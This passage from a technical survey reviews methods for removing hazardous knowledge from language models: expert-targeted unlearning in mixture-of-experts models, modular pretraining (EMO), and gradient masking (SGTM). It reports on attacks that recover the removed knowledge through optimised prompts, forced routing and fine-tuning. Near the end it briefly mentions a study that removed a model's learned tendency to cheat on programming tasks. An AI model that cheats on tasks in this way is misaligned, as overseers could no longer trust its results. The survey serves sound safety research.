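Here g is the list of router weights in that layer, and a is a list with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for every other. With three experts and the first one chosen, router weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. If the weights shift to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the penalty rises to 1.26.

Adding SEUF to RMU preserved much more of the models' general ability. On Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU alone lowered WMDP to 26.1% and MMLU to 35.6%. With SEUF, the scores were 25.4% and 53.5%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU was 45.4% with RMU alone and 54.2% with SEUF, close to the original 55.5%. Forgetting was slightly weaker with SEUF, with WMDP at 28.6% instead of 25.3%.

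Zhuang and colleagues compared updates to different numbers of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite at about the same level of forgetting. MMLU was 51.0% after updating one expert, 46.5% after updating six in the same layer, and 25.7% after updating six across different layers. It is surprising that changing one expert is enough to make the model forget a subject, because one expert in one layer is unlikely to contain everything the model knows about it. More likely, the altered expert adds something to the token's running vector that overrides what other layers contribute, as Hase and colleagues suggested for edits to single facts.

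A control with a randomly chosen expert supports this reading for one of the models. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, applying RMU to a random expert lowered WMDP to 27.2%, slightly further than SEUF did, and left MMLU at 51.8%. The choice of expert mattered much more on Qwen1.5-MoE, where the random one left WMDP at 35.1%. Zhuang and colleagues emphasise the Qwen result, but the DeepSeek result shows that successful forgetting doesn't prove that the method found where the knowledge was.

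They also attacked an unlearned model with prompts optimised to make it answer. After 5,000 optimisation steps for each of 400 prompts, its score on the forgotten facts was still about 1%. This is good evidence of resistance to prompting, but the attack didn't change the model's weights.

### Testing the bypassed experts

If unlearning only sends tokens to other experts, sending them back should recover the knowledge. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by forcing an unlearned model to use the experts that its router had chosen before unlearning. This raised the WMDP score from 26% to 37% after ordinary unlearning, and from 25% to 33% after SEUF.

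The forced routes recovered 11% of the forgotten questions after ordinary unlearning and 8% after SEUF, so both methods had left some knowledge recoverable. But most of the loss must have had a cause other than routing, such as changes to the experts themselves or to the vectors reaching them.

GRIP replaces SEUF's penalty with a strict rule for changing the router. If a retain-set token with vector x originally used an expert, then any change Δ to that expert's row of router weights must satisfy

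Δ · x = 0

so that the expert's score stays the same. For x = (1, 2), a change of (2, −1) satisfies the rule because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, while a change of (1, 0) does not. On retain-set tokens that used other experts, the score may change as long as it doesn't rise enough for the router to select this expert. GRIP leaves the weights inside all experts free to change, because Zhu and colleagues think that the knowledge is spread over several of them. Since enforcing the rule exactly on a whole retain set would be too expensive, they approximate it on small batches.

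On retain-set text, the overlap between the experts chosen before and after unlearning was 0.43 with RMU alone, 0.89 with SEUF and 0.96 with GRIP, where 1 means no change. Accuracy on the knowledge to be kept was 35%, 58% and 65% respectively, at similar levels of forgetting. Forcing the model to use its old routes after GRIP raised its WMDP score only from 24% to 27%. Freezing the router's weights instead of using GRIP gave an overlap of 0.57 and an accuracy of 32%, which confirms that routing can change even when the router's weights are fixed.

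GRIP's rule applies to the retain set, so it limits the rerouting of hazardous questions only indirectly. The forced-route test is therefore better evidence of removal than the overlap figure. The ranking was similar when the questions were asked as poems, with the model scoring 29% after GRIP, 34% after SEUF and 37% after ordinary unlearning.

### Protecting the experts that change

Zhuang and colleagues found that updating several experts did more harm than updating one. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, offer an explanation. An expert receives training signals only from the tokens that the router sends to it. For a common form of unlearning, the signal that reaches an expert is

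−p_f · G_f + λ · p_r · G_r

where p_f and p_r are the shares of forget-set and retain-set tokens that use the expert, G_f and G_r are the average gradients from those tokens, and λ is the weight on preserving other knowledge. If an expert processes 40% of the forget set but only 5% of the retain set, and λ is 1, the pressure to forget has eight times the weight of the pressure to preserve. Raising λ strengthens protection everywhere, including in experts that already have plenty.

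The unlearning method TRACE selects experts that process an unusually large share of the forget set and gives extra weight to retain-set tokens that pass through them. The table compares it with SEUF and with ordinary gradient difference, which worsens predictions on the forget set while preserving them on the retain set.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP-Bio | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP-Bio | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
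|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.4 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 56.7 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 23.0 | 32.7 | 37.2 |
| SEUF | 26.7 | 49.2 | 26.0 | 45.5 |
| TRACE without reweighting | 25.1 | 57.3 | 24.2 | 53.4 |
| Full TRACE | 26.6 | 58.2 | 26.2 | 55.4 |

TRACE brings WMDP-Bio accuracy close to chance with little loss on MMLU, so updating several experts doesn't necessarily ruin a model. Most of the improvement over gradient difference comes from updating only the selected experts. Reweighting adds 0.9 points of MMLU on one model and 2.1 on the other. The comparison doesn't include updating a random group of experts of the same size, so the gain from updating only the selected experts may come from changing fewer weights, as with the *CLUE* results. The MMLU average may also hide a larger loss in harmless biology.

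### What fine-tuning brings back

The main tests of SEUF, GRIP and TRACE evaluate the model right after unlearning, change the prompt or force a different route. None of them involves further training, so they don't show whether the unlearning would survive it.

The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who applied nine general unlearning methods to MoE models, but not SEUF, GRIP or TRACE, and then fine-tuned the models. Fine-tuning largely reversed RMU's removal on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2. On Intern-S2, the WMDP-Bio score rose from 37.4% to 82.0%, compared with 84.5% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. On Gemma 4, the score rose from 29.2% to 60.8% after RMU and from 28.6% to 77.4% after gradient difference.

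Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data, so the models had little opportunity to relearn the biology. Most of the knowledge that came back had probably remained in their weights after unlearning. Cybersecurity knowledge returned less completely. On Qwen3.5, fine-tuning after RMU raised the WMDP cybersecurity score from 27.5% to 40.6%, while the original model scored 55.3% after the same fine-tuning.

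Methods designed for MoE models might be more robust, especially GRIP, which left less knowledge in the bypassed experts. But Jin and colleagues object that methods such as SEUF overwrite weights in experts that stay in the delivered model, so later training can change those weights again. Deleting an expert avoids this problem, although the remaining experts may hold the same knowledge or learn to compensate. Jin and colleagues' method adds new experts for the hazardous knowledge, then deletes them.

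Restoring the capability for authorised users should take little extra storage with SEUF, because a provider could keep the original versions of the one altered expert and its router and swap them back in. GRIP and TRACE change more of the model, so the provider would have to store more, possibly including a second copy of every expert with GRIP.

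## EMO: experts grouped by training on whole documents

SEUF, GRIP and TRACE start from a trained model and have to work with whatever its experts learned. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead changes pretraining so that experts used for similar text form groups. The method needs no subject labels, only the boundaries between documents, because the words of one document are usually about one subject. EMO therefore falls between designed and emergent modularity. Training pushes the experts into groups, but nobody decides whether there is a biology group or which experts belong to it.

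EMO's main purpose was to save memory. Someone who needs a model only for mathematics could load just the mathematics experts. Restriction does the reverse by removing one subject's experts and keeping everything else.

### ModuleFormer

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had already argued that modules could emerge from unlabelled text if the training objective encouraged them. They added a loss to the router that simplifies to

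−H(m) + average of H(m | x)

where H(m) measures how evenly the router uses the experts over a whole batch, and H(m | x) measures how evenly it spreads a single token x over them. Training makes this quantity small, so the router learns to use all the experts but to choose only a few for each token. With four experts, a router that gives each token entirely to one expert and divides the tokens evenly scores −log 4, or about −1.39, the lowest possible value. A router that spreads every token over all four scores 0.

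The formula doesn't take subject matter into account, so a router that sends prepositions to one expert and nouns to another can score as well as one that separates law from biology. Still, Shen and colleagues found that different kinds of text used more distinct sets of experts with this loss than with a standard load-balancing loss. They also fine-tuned a model on Python code while pushing it to use fewer experts, and could then remove 40% to 50% of its parameters without lowering its score on HumanEval. But when Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, their version did no better than a standard MoE model and got much worse once fewer than 40% of the experts remained.

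### How a document gets its pool

EMO applies its constraint to whole documents. The router gives each token t a probability pₜ(i) for each expert i, and EMO averages these probabilities over the T tokens of a document:

p̄(i) = (1/T) · Σₜ pₜ(i)

The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool, D. Every token then has to choose its experts from the pool, using the rescaled probabilities

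p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), with the sum over the experts j in D

for experts in the pool, and zero for all others. The token goes to the k experts with the highest values.

Suppose a layer has four experts, d is 2, k is 1, and a document has three tokens with these probabilities:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
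| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. An ordinary model would send token 3 to expert 3. EMO rescales its probabilities for the pool to 0.33 and 0.67, so the token goes to expert 2, which has to learn to process it. Over many documents, the experts in a pool learn from the same texts, and the router learns to choose them together.

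The pool size, d, controls how strict the constraint is. If d equals k, every token in a document uses the same experts, and if d equals the total number of routed experts, the model is an ordinary MoE. Wang, Bhagia and Min first tried a fixed pool of 32. That model scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all of them, so it had adapted to one pool size. They then drew d at random for each document, from 8 up to the total. This raised the score with all the experts to 38.1%, and the score with 8 experts from 29.6% to 33.7%.

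Load balancing also needed a change. When developers compute the penalty for uneven use over a small batch, it pushes text on one subject to spread over many experts, which works against the pools. EMO's penalty is

n · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

where n is the number of routed experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is its average routing probability. Wang, Bhagia and Min combined the token shares from many documents across their processors, so each document can keep to its own pool as long as the documents together use all the experts evenly. Training was unstable without this change.

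### What the constraint costs

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion. Each model has 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared, and each token uses eight. The table gives scores in percent with all experts available.

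| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The EMO paper describes its model as matching the standard one, which is slightly generous. EMO scores lower on everything except MMLU, and shorter runs of 130 billion tokens showed the same pattern. The losses are small, but the constraint probably causes them. Isolation may not always reduce performance. The model in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which isolates knowledge by the source of the text, averaged 56.0% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for a standard transformer of the same size.

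### Keeping a quarter of the experts

To choose experts for a subject, the researchers gave the model sample questions, ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing probability, and kept the highest-ranked ones. They did this separately for each of 16 subject categories in MMLU and 13 in MMLU-Pro. EMO lost about one percentage point on average with 25% of its experts and about three with 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively.

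The ranking evidently identified useful experts, since randomly chosen ones soon scored no better than guessing as the subsets shrank. One sample question was enough to rank the experts if the prompt included several worked examples. The pruning method EASY-EP gave similar results for EMO, but the standard model still performed poorly with it.

The difference also shows in the text the models write. When each model kept only eight experts for school mathematics, the standard model answered a question about hours of sleep by repeating "2005", while EMO answered correctly. On a harder question, EMO's eight experts got the answer wrong but still wrote readable sentences. A small group of EMO's experts therefore has enough general language ability to work without the others.

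The three-point loss matters more because EMO's scores are modest. On MMLU, keeping 16 experts lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 39.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a sixth of its margin over chance. The averages also leave out each test's "other" category, which holds questions that fit no subject. In the shorter training runs, EMO's subsets did worse on these questions than models of the same size trained from scratch, as one would expect if each group of experts covers only some subjects.

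### Topics and prepositions

To see what the groups had in common, Wang, Bhagia and Min sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, then gave each cluster a short description. The standard model's clusters had labels such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's included health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. According to the announcement from EMO's developer, Ai2 (*EMO*, 2026), EMO puts almost every token of a health article in the health cluster, while the standard model's largest cluster for the same article is possessives and definite articles.

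Part of this follows directly from the training, which makes the tokens of a document share experts. Different documents on the same topic also use similar experts, which is more informative because the training gave the router no information about which documents belonged together. A larger comparison, which averaged expert use over 20 million web documents already labeled with one of 24 topics, supports this. In the standard model, most pairs of topics had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 means identical use. In EMO, similarity was mostly below 0.4, especially in the later layers.

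In the early layers, neither model separated topics much. This could make knowledge harder to remove, because EMO's groups may be least distinct where some of the facts are stored. Guo and colleagues found that models look up facts in fairly early layers, but the comparison is loose because their models weren't MoE models and the facts were about athletes.

### Adding the pools late

Most developers who might want modular experts already have a trained model. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore took the standard model after it had trained on a trillion tokens and applied the document pools only during the final 50 billion tokens, about 5% of the training. The table gives MMLU scores without further fine-tuning.

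| Experts kept | EMO | Pools added late |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 32 experts, the late version loses 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO and about 10 for the standard model. A short final phase seems to achieve more than half of the benefit, and on GSM8K the late version with all its experts scores a point higher than EMO (13.0% against 12.0%). This is encouraging for running part of an existing model but less so for restriction, because the late version learned most of its knowledge before the pools existed, and the final phase does not specifically train it to erase copies outside a subject's group.

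### Whether the other experts lack the subject

Even if 32 experts are enough for biology, deleting them might not remove the model's ability to answer biology questions. The subset experiments don't show whether it would, because Wang, Bhagia and Min tested only the experts they kept. Suppose a model scores 43% on biology questions with all its experts and 41% with only its 32 biology experts. The other 96 might score 25%, or they might also score 41%, and either score would fit the published results.

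The training gives some reasons to expect that knowledge of biology remains outside the biology group. It does not penalise an expert for learning a subject that another group already covers. Pool sizes were also random, so about four-fifths of documents had a pool of more than 32 experts, and the average pool included more than half of all experts. A virology paper could therefore train many experts that would not rank among the top 32 for biology, though each token still used only a few. A newspaper report on an outbreak might go to the news experts and train them on some virology too. The shared expert and the attention layers learn from every document, and deleting a group leaves them in place.

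Measurements on ordinary MoE models suggest how a subset of experts can be sufficient for a subject without holding all the neurons important to it. Zhou and colleagues found that 10% of the experts held between 53% and 84% of the neurons in a subject's top 1% by importance, but only between 36% and 62% of those in the top 12.5%. The most important neurons are concentrated in a few experts, while many less important ones are spread over the rest. EMO may concentrate a subject's neurons more, but nobody seems to have measured this.

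EMO likely has one advantage over ordinary MoE models for restriction. Its small groups of experts can write coherent text by themselves, so deleting one group should leave the others still able to write.

Wang, Bhagia and Min list removal as a future direction and do not claim to have shown that it works. They suggest switching off groups associated with gambling or adult content in applications for children, and making biomedical knowledge available only under certain conditions. They present this as a potential alternative to filtering the training data. Ai2 also lists control among the open questions.

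### The missing experiment

The researcher would first list the experts that virology text uses much more than other text does. A list made for keeping experts is unsuitable, because it may include experts that every subject uses. The researcher would delete the listed experts and test the remaining model on virology and on neighbouring subjects such as immunology. They would then repeat the test with an equal number of random experts deleted, and again with the standard MoE. An EMO model trained without virology papers would serve as the reference point.

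The last step would be fine-tuning, again with the filtered model for comparison. Roland and colleagues make this comparison for GRAM. Jin and colleagues also test whether removal survives fine-tuning, but they delete the hazardous-knowledge experts only after fine-tuning the model. In both cases, the developers decided in advance which module would receive the hazardous material.

No later study appears to have run this experiment on EMO. Ai2 has released both EMO and its matched baseline, so only the filtered model would need to be pretrained. EMO scores only 43% on MMLU, so it may start too close to chance on WMDP for a drop to be visible. Prediction error on virology text would probably be a better measure.

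Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, 2026) ran the deletion part of the experiment on an ordinary model, Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer plus a shared one. They chose 16 experts for each of three languages and three kinds of skill, and fixed these choices before deleting anything. A group counted as a module if deleting it did more damage than deleting random experts and if the largest side effect was at most a third of the intended effect. Side effects were measured on the other languages when a language's experts were deleted, and on the other skills when a skill's experts were deleted. The table gives the rise in prediction error.

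| Experts deleted | Intended effect | Threshold from random deletions | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Programming | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given |

On these figures, Arabic, Spanish and mathematics meet the rule, but only Arabic still does after allowing for sampling error. Mathematics also looks less separate when the model has to solve problems. Deleting the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 points on a mathematics test and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, both of which virology lacks.

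Their method may understate how modular the model is. They seem to have deleted the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, although experts with the same number in different layers are otherwise unrelated. Deleting too little can also hide an effect. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed a single expert at one layer and found no reliable loss specific to the concept the expert seemed to be tied to, perhaps because the rest of the model compensated.

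Running the same test on EMO and its baseline would show whether document pools make a subject easier to delete as well as easier to keep. Salomone and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so the test would not show how much further training it would take to restore a deleted subject. That is unknown even for Arabic, their clearest case.

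## Gradient masking: reserving heads and neurons for one subject

EMO's training sorts experts into groups, but the developer has to find out afterwards which group learned biology. With gradient routing, the developer chooses before training which part of the model will learn it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method, in which the label on a piece of training text determines which weights that text may change.

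A language model learns from a text by predicting it, and the loss measures the error in its predictions. For each weight, training computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weight a little to lower the loss. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask. If the mask is 0 for a given text and weight, that text doesn't change the weight. The model still uses the whole network to predict the text.

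### Early results

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was all the stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, a fifth of the total. They added neurons to some layers and, during training, routed the gradients from chosen words in those stories to the new neurons. They then deleted these neurons and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning on the other stories.

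When only some of the tree stories were labelled, gradient masking removed more than filtering with the same labels, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering withstood retraining best. Gradient masking also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text masked.

A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters used a subject closer to hazardous knowledge. The researchers routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on specialist biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so the deletion was not selective. The loss on biology was further above its original level than the loss on web pages (0.182 against 0.032) only after 32 steps of repair on web pages and a brief retraining on two biology texts.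 The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* presents these last two figures as the effect of the deletion alone, which makes the method look more selective than it was.

### Three kinds of training text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In each layer, they reserve 64 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for the subject they want to remove. Each training text falls into one of three groups, shown here with biology as the subject.

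| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Training on the second group of texts prepares the model for this, because the other weights are trained to predict ordinary text without the reserved ones.

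SGTM shows that developers can choose what attention heads learn, too. Bair and colleagues had to search about a thousand heads to find the few that mathematics depends on, whereas Shilov and colleagues choose a head in advance and train it to hold the subject. But they always delete the head and the neurons together, so their results don't show how much of the subject the head holds.

### Where to put the mask

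Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients of activations, the values that neurons output. SGTM instead masks the gradients of the weights, which lets less of the subject leak into the rest of the model.

A neuron outside the reserved set might receive the value 1, multiply it by an incoming weight of 2, and pass the result through an outgoing weight of 3, which gives an output of 6. If raising the output by one unit would raise the loss by one unit, the gradient is 1 × 3 = 3 for the incoming weight and 2 for the outgoing weight.

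Masking the neuron's activation gradient sets the gradient of its incoming weight to zero, but not that of its outgoing weight, which depends on the error at the output rather than on anything passed back through the neuron. A biology text can therefore still change the outgoing weight, which stays in the model after the parts reserved for biology are deleted. Masking the gradients of the weights themselves sets both to zero.

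Activation masking also stops the error signal from travelling back through the neuron to earlier layers, so the reserved weights in those layers are updated using a distorted signal. SGTM lets the signal through and discards only the unwanted updates. It also covers every layer, while Cloud and colleagues masked only some. When Shilov and colleagues used the older version to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model's final losses were roughly those of a model only 20% of the way through training on filtered data.

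### Removing Spanish

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved some of its weights for Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. SGTM treated these stories like any other unlabelled text, while the filter they compared it with left them in the training data.

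Whenever any Spanish lacked a label, the SGTM model ended up worse at both Spanish and English than the filtered model. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training, but by then the filtered model was already better at Spanish than the SGTM model ended up. The SGTM model's final Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained with a perfect filter.

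Deleting weights can raise the loss for a trivial reason, if the model stops assigning any probability to Spanish words. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a small correction before measuring the loss, which could raise or lower each token's probability in all contexts. They also applied it to the filtered models. The Spanish loss was still high after the correction.

To measure how much the other weights had learned from unlabelled Spanish, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve linking the number of Spanish tokens to the loss, though for this measurement they left out the correction. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the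 ratio *leakage*:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%

Filtering has 100% leakage by this definition, because the model trains normally on every token the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging. But leakage is a proportion, and the largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the absolute amount of Spanish that leaked may have fallen much less, or even risen. Spanish is also easy to separate from English because most of its words are different. This advantage, which Arabic also had in Command A+, wouldn't carry over to virology, so virology could well leak more.

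### Absorption

The low leakage is probably due to *absorption*, a mechanism Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Training on labelled Spanish text builds knowledge of Spanish in the reserved weights. Those weights are also active on unlabelled Spanish, so the model already predicts it fairly well, and little error remains for the other weights to learn from. Unlabelled Spanish then mostly improves the reserved weights.

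In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's running vector. That position also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Absorption needs the reserved weights to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which gives each kind of text its own expert and uses only one expert at a time. Unlabelled tree stories went to the expert for ordinary stories, which had to learn about trees by itself. Unless every tree story had a label, deleting the tree expert made the model better at predicting tree stories.

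Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels, removed the masks, and measured how strongly new Spanish and English texts would update the reserved weights and the other weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish produced larger updates in the reserved weights than in the others, and English did the opposite. The reserved weights also received much larger updates from Spanish than from English, as expected if absorption occurs.

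The other weights, however, received updates of similar size from both languages. If size alone mattered, unlabelled Spanish would train them about as much as English does. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters too, but they didn't measure it. The gradients are therefore good evidence that unlabelled Spanish reaches the reserved weights, but the leakage figures are better evidence that little of it ends up in the others.

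A reader of *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* raised a related worry that gradients passing back through the reserved weights could teach the subject to earlier layers. SGTM prevents this for labelled text by masking all the other weights, but nothing prevents it for unlabelled text. The low leakage there is therefore a result of training, and it might not hold for every subject.

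A later experiment suggests that SGTM also reorganises the rest of the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models on Wikipedia, varying the share of training steps that used SGTM from none to all, and kept the reserved weights in place. With more SGTM, the models' internal states for biology became more distinct from those for other subjects. Those for articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from the rest, but less. Training had treated these articles like any other non-biology text, so the researchers suspect that absorption was acting on the unlabelled biology in them.

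They then applied three standard unlearning methods to all six models. With two of the methods, one of them RMU, the same amount of forgetting caused the models trained with the most SGTM to lose about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model. With the third, the advantage was small.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second SGTM experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues took their labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which classified 3.7% of the text as biology. They added no artificial labeling errors because the labels were already imperfect. For example, an article about a disease may be labeled as medicine and still contain a good deal of biology.

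They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted each loss into a compute penalty to make it easier to interpret. A penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less compute than its full training used. A high penalty is the goal for biology.

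| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology, and the loss rose across many biology tokens, not just a few extreme ones. The 99% figure is less certain than the others because it corresponds to less computing than the smallest comparison model used. SGTM also gave a better trade-off than both filters when Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment to remove military history and warfare instead.

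SGTM's penalty on general subjects was about 5%, or 6% by another figure in the paper. This was higher than the penalty from filtering, because the filtered models used the computing they saved to train on other text. An ordinary model would need about 14% less computing to match the SGTM model on general subjects than to match the weakly filtered one.

SGTM was less selective on subjects close to biology. Its penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment was 38%, a substantial reduction in harmless knowledge, compared with 7% for the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues point out that at any given loss on these subjects during training, SGTM had a higher biology loss than the weak filter. This is a fair comparison of the two methods' efficiency, but a developer who mainly wants to keep medicine intact might still choose the weak filter.

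### The version for authorised users

In the main experiment, the model had little of the biology ability that the reserved weights were supposed to provide for authorised users. The biology penalty was 85% even before those weights were deleted, probably because labelled biology articles could update only one head and 64 neurons per layer.

Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser design that reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles update the shared token embeddings, which give each token its initial vector, and the shared outgoing feed-forward weights. The biology penalty before deletion fell to 30%, and the penalty on general subjects disappeared. After deletion, the biology penalty was 88%, compared with about 95% for filtering. In these designs, better restorability came with less thorough removal.

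### Relearning

To test how easily biology knowledge could be restored, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model with RMU applied took 50 steps, the weakly filtered model took 325, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models each took 350. Each step contained about 260,000 biology tokens, so the SGTM model needed about 92 million, or about two-thirds as many as the roughly 137 million in the training corpus.

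SGTM's model was slightly worse at general subjects before relearning, which might have slowed its relearning of biology. In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models taken from earlier in training, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. However, its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. The result is still strong, because SGTM was on a par with filtering and far ahead of RMU.

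A removed capability can be made harder to restore than it is after filtering alone, though. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical texts and then, after every 50 training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed texts. Their model, with about one billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to reach the unfiltered model's loss on such papers, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. These counts can't be compared with SGTM's because they come from a different procedure. The method also creates no module that a developer could switch back on for authorised users.

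### How much imperfect labels matter

The main argument for SGTM over filtering is that nobody can label a huge training corpus perfectly. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. A developer can keep more of the data only by letting more hazardous text through, and larger models may learn more from that text.

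The Spanish experiment supports this argument over a wide range of labeling errors. Shilov and colleagues varied both the share of Spanish text that the labels caught and the share of English text wrongly labeled as Spanish. Unless the labels caught all the Spanish, SGTM generally removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did, and its advantage was greatest when they caught between 40% and 80%. With accurate labels, SGTM had little advantage and harmed the model's English more than it did with less accurate ones.

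*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) makes the best case for the opposing view, that filtering can work even with a poor classifier. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. But a developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove any text that might be medical. This should catch nearly all the medical text and still leave enough other text for a large model to learn from. In their experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge once the models were large enough, though it also somewhat lowered performance on other subjects.

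Rathi and Radford also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserves the harmless parts of a mixed text. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens made learning medicine about 7,000 times less compute-efficient, compared with about 30 times for removing whole documents. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM only with filters that remove whole stories or articles, so its advantage might shrink or disappear against a good token filter, at least for a developer who needs only the restricted model.

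### From small models to large ones

Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. Their models were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so they measured how well the models predict biology text, not whether the models can answer questions about it. Biology also makes up a larger share of Wikipedia than a narrow hazardous subject would of a real training corpus, which gives the reserved weights more to learn from. Shilov and colleagues didn't test MoE models, and they expect that users could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, as with a filtered model. SGTM has to start at the beginning of pretraining, whereas Jin and colleagues mask gradients in an already trained model.

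Researchers have since used gradient routing in much larger models. Roland and colleagues pretrained GRAM models with up to five billion parameters. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) routed updates to adapters in a trained model with 32 billion parameters. However, they were removing a tendency to cheat on programming tasks, and a behavior learned in fine-tuning may be easier to confine than a subject that appears throughout the pretraining corpus.

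## GRAM: removable modules trained for each sensitive domain

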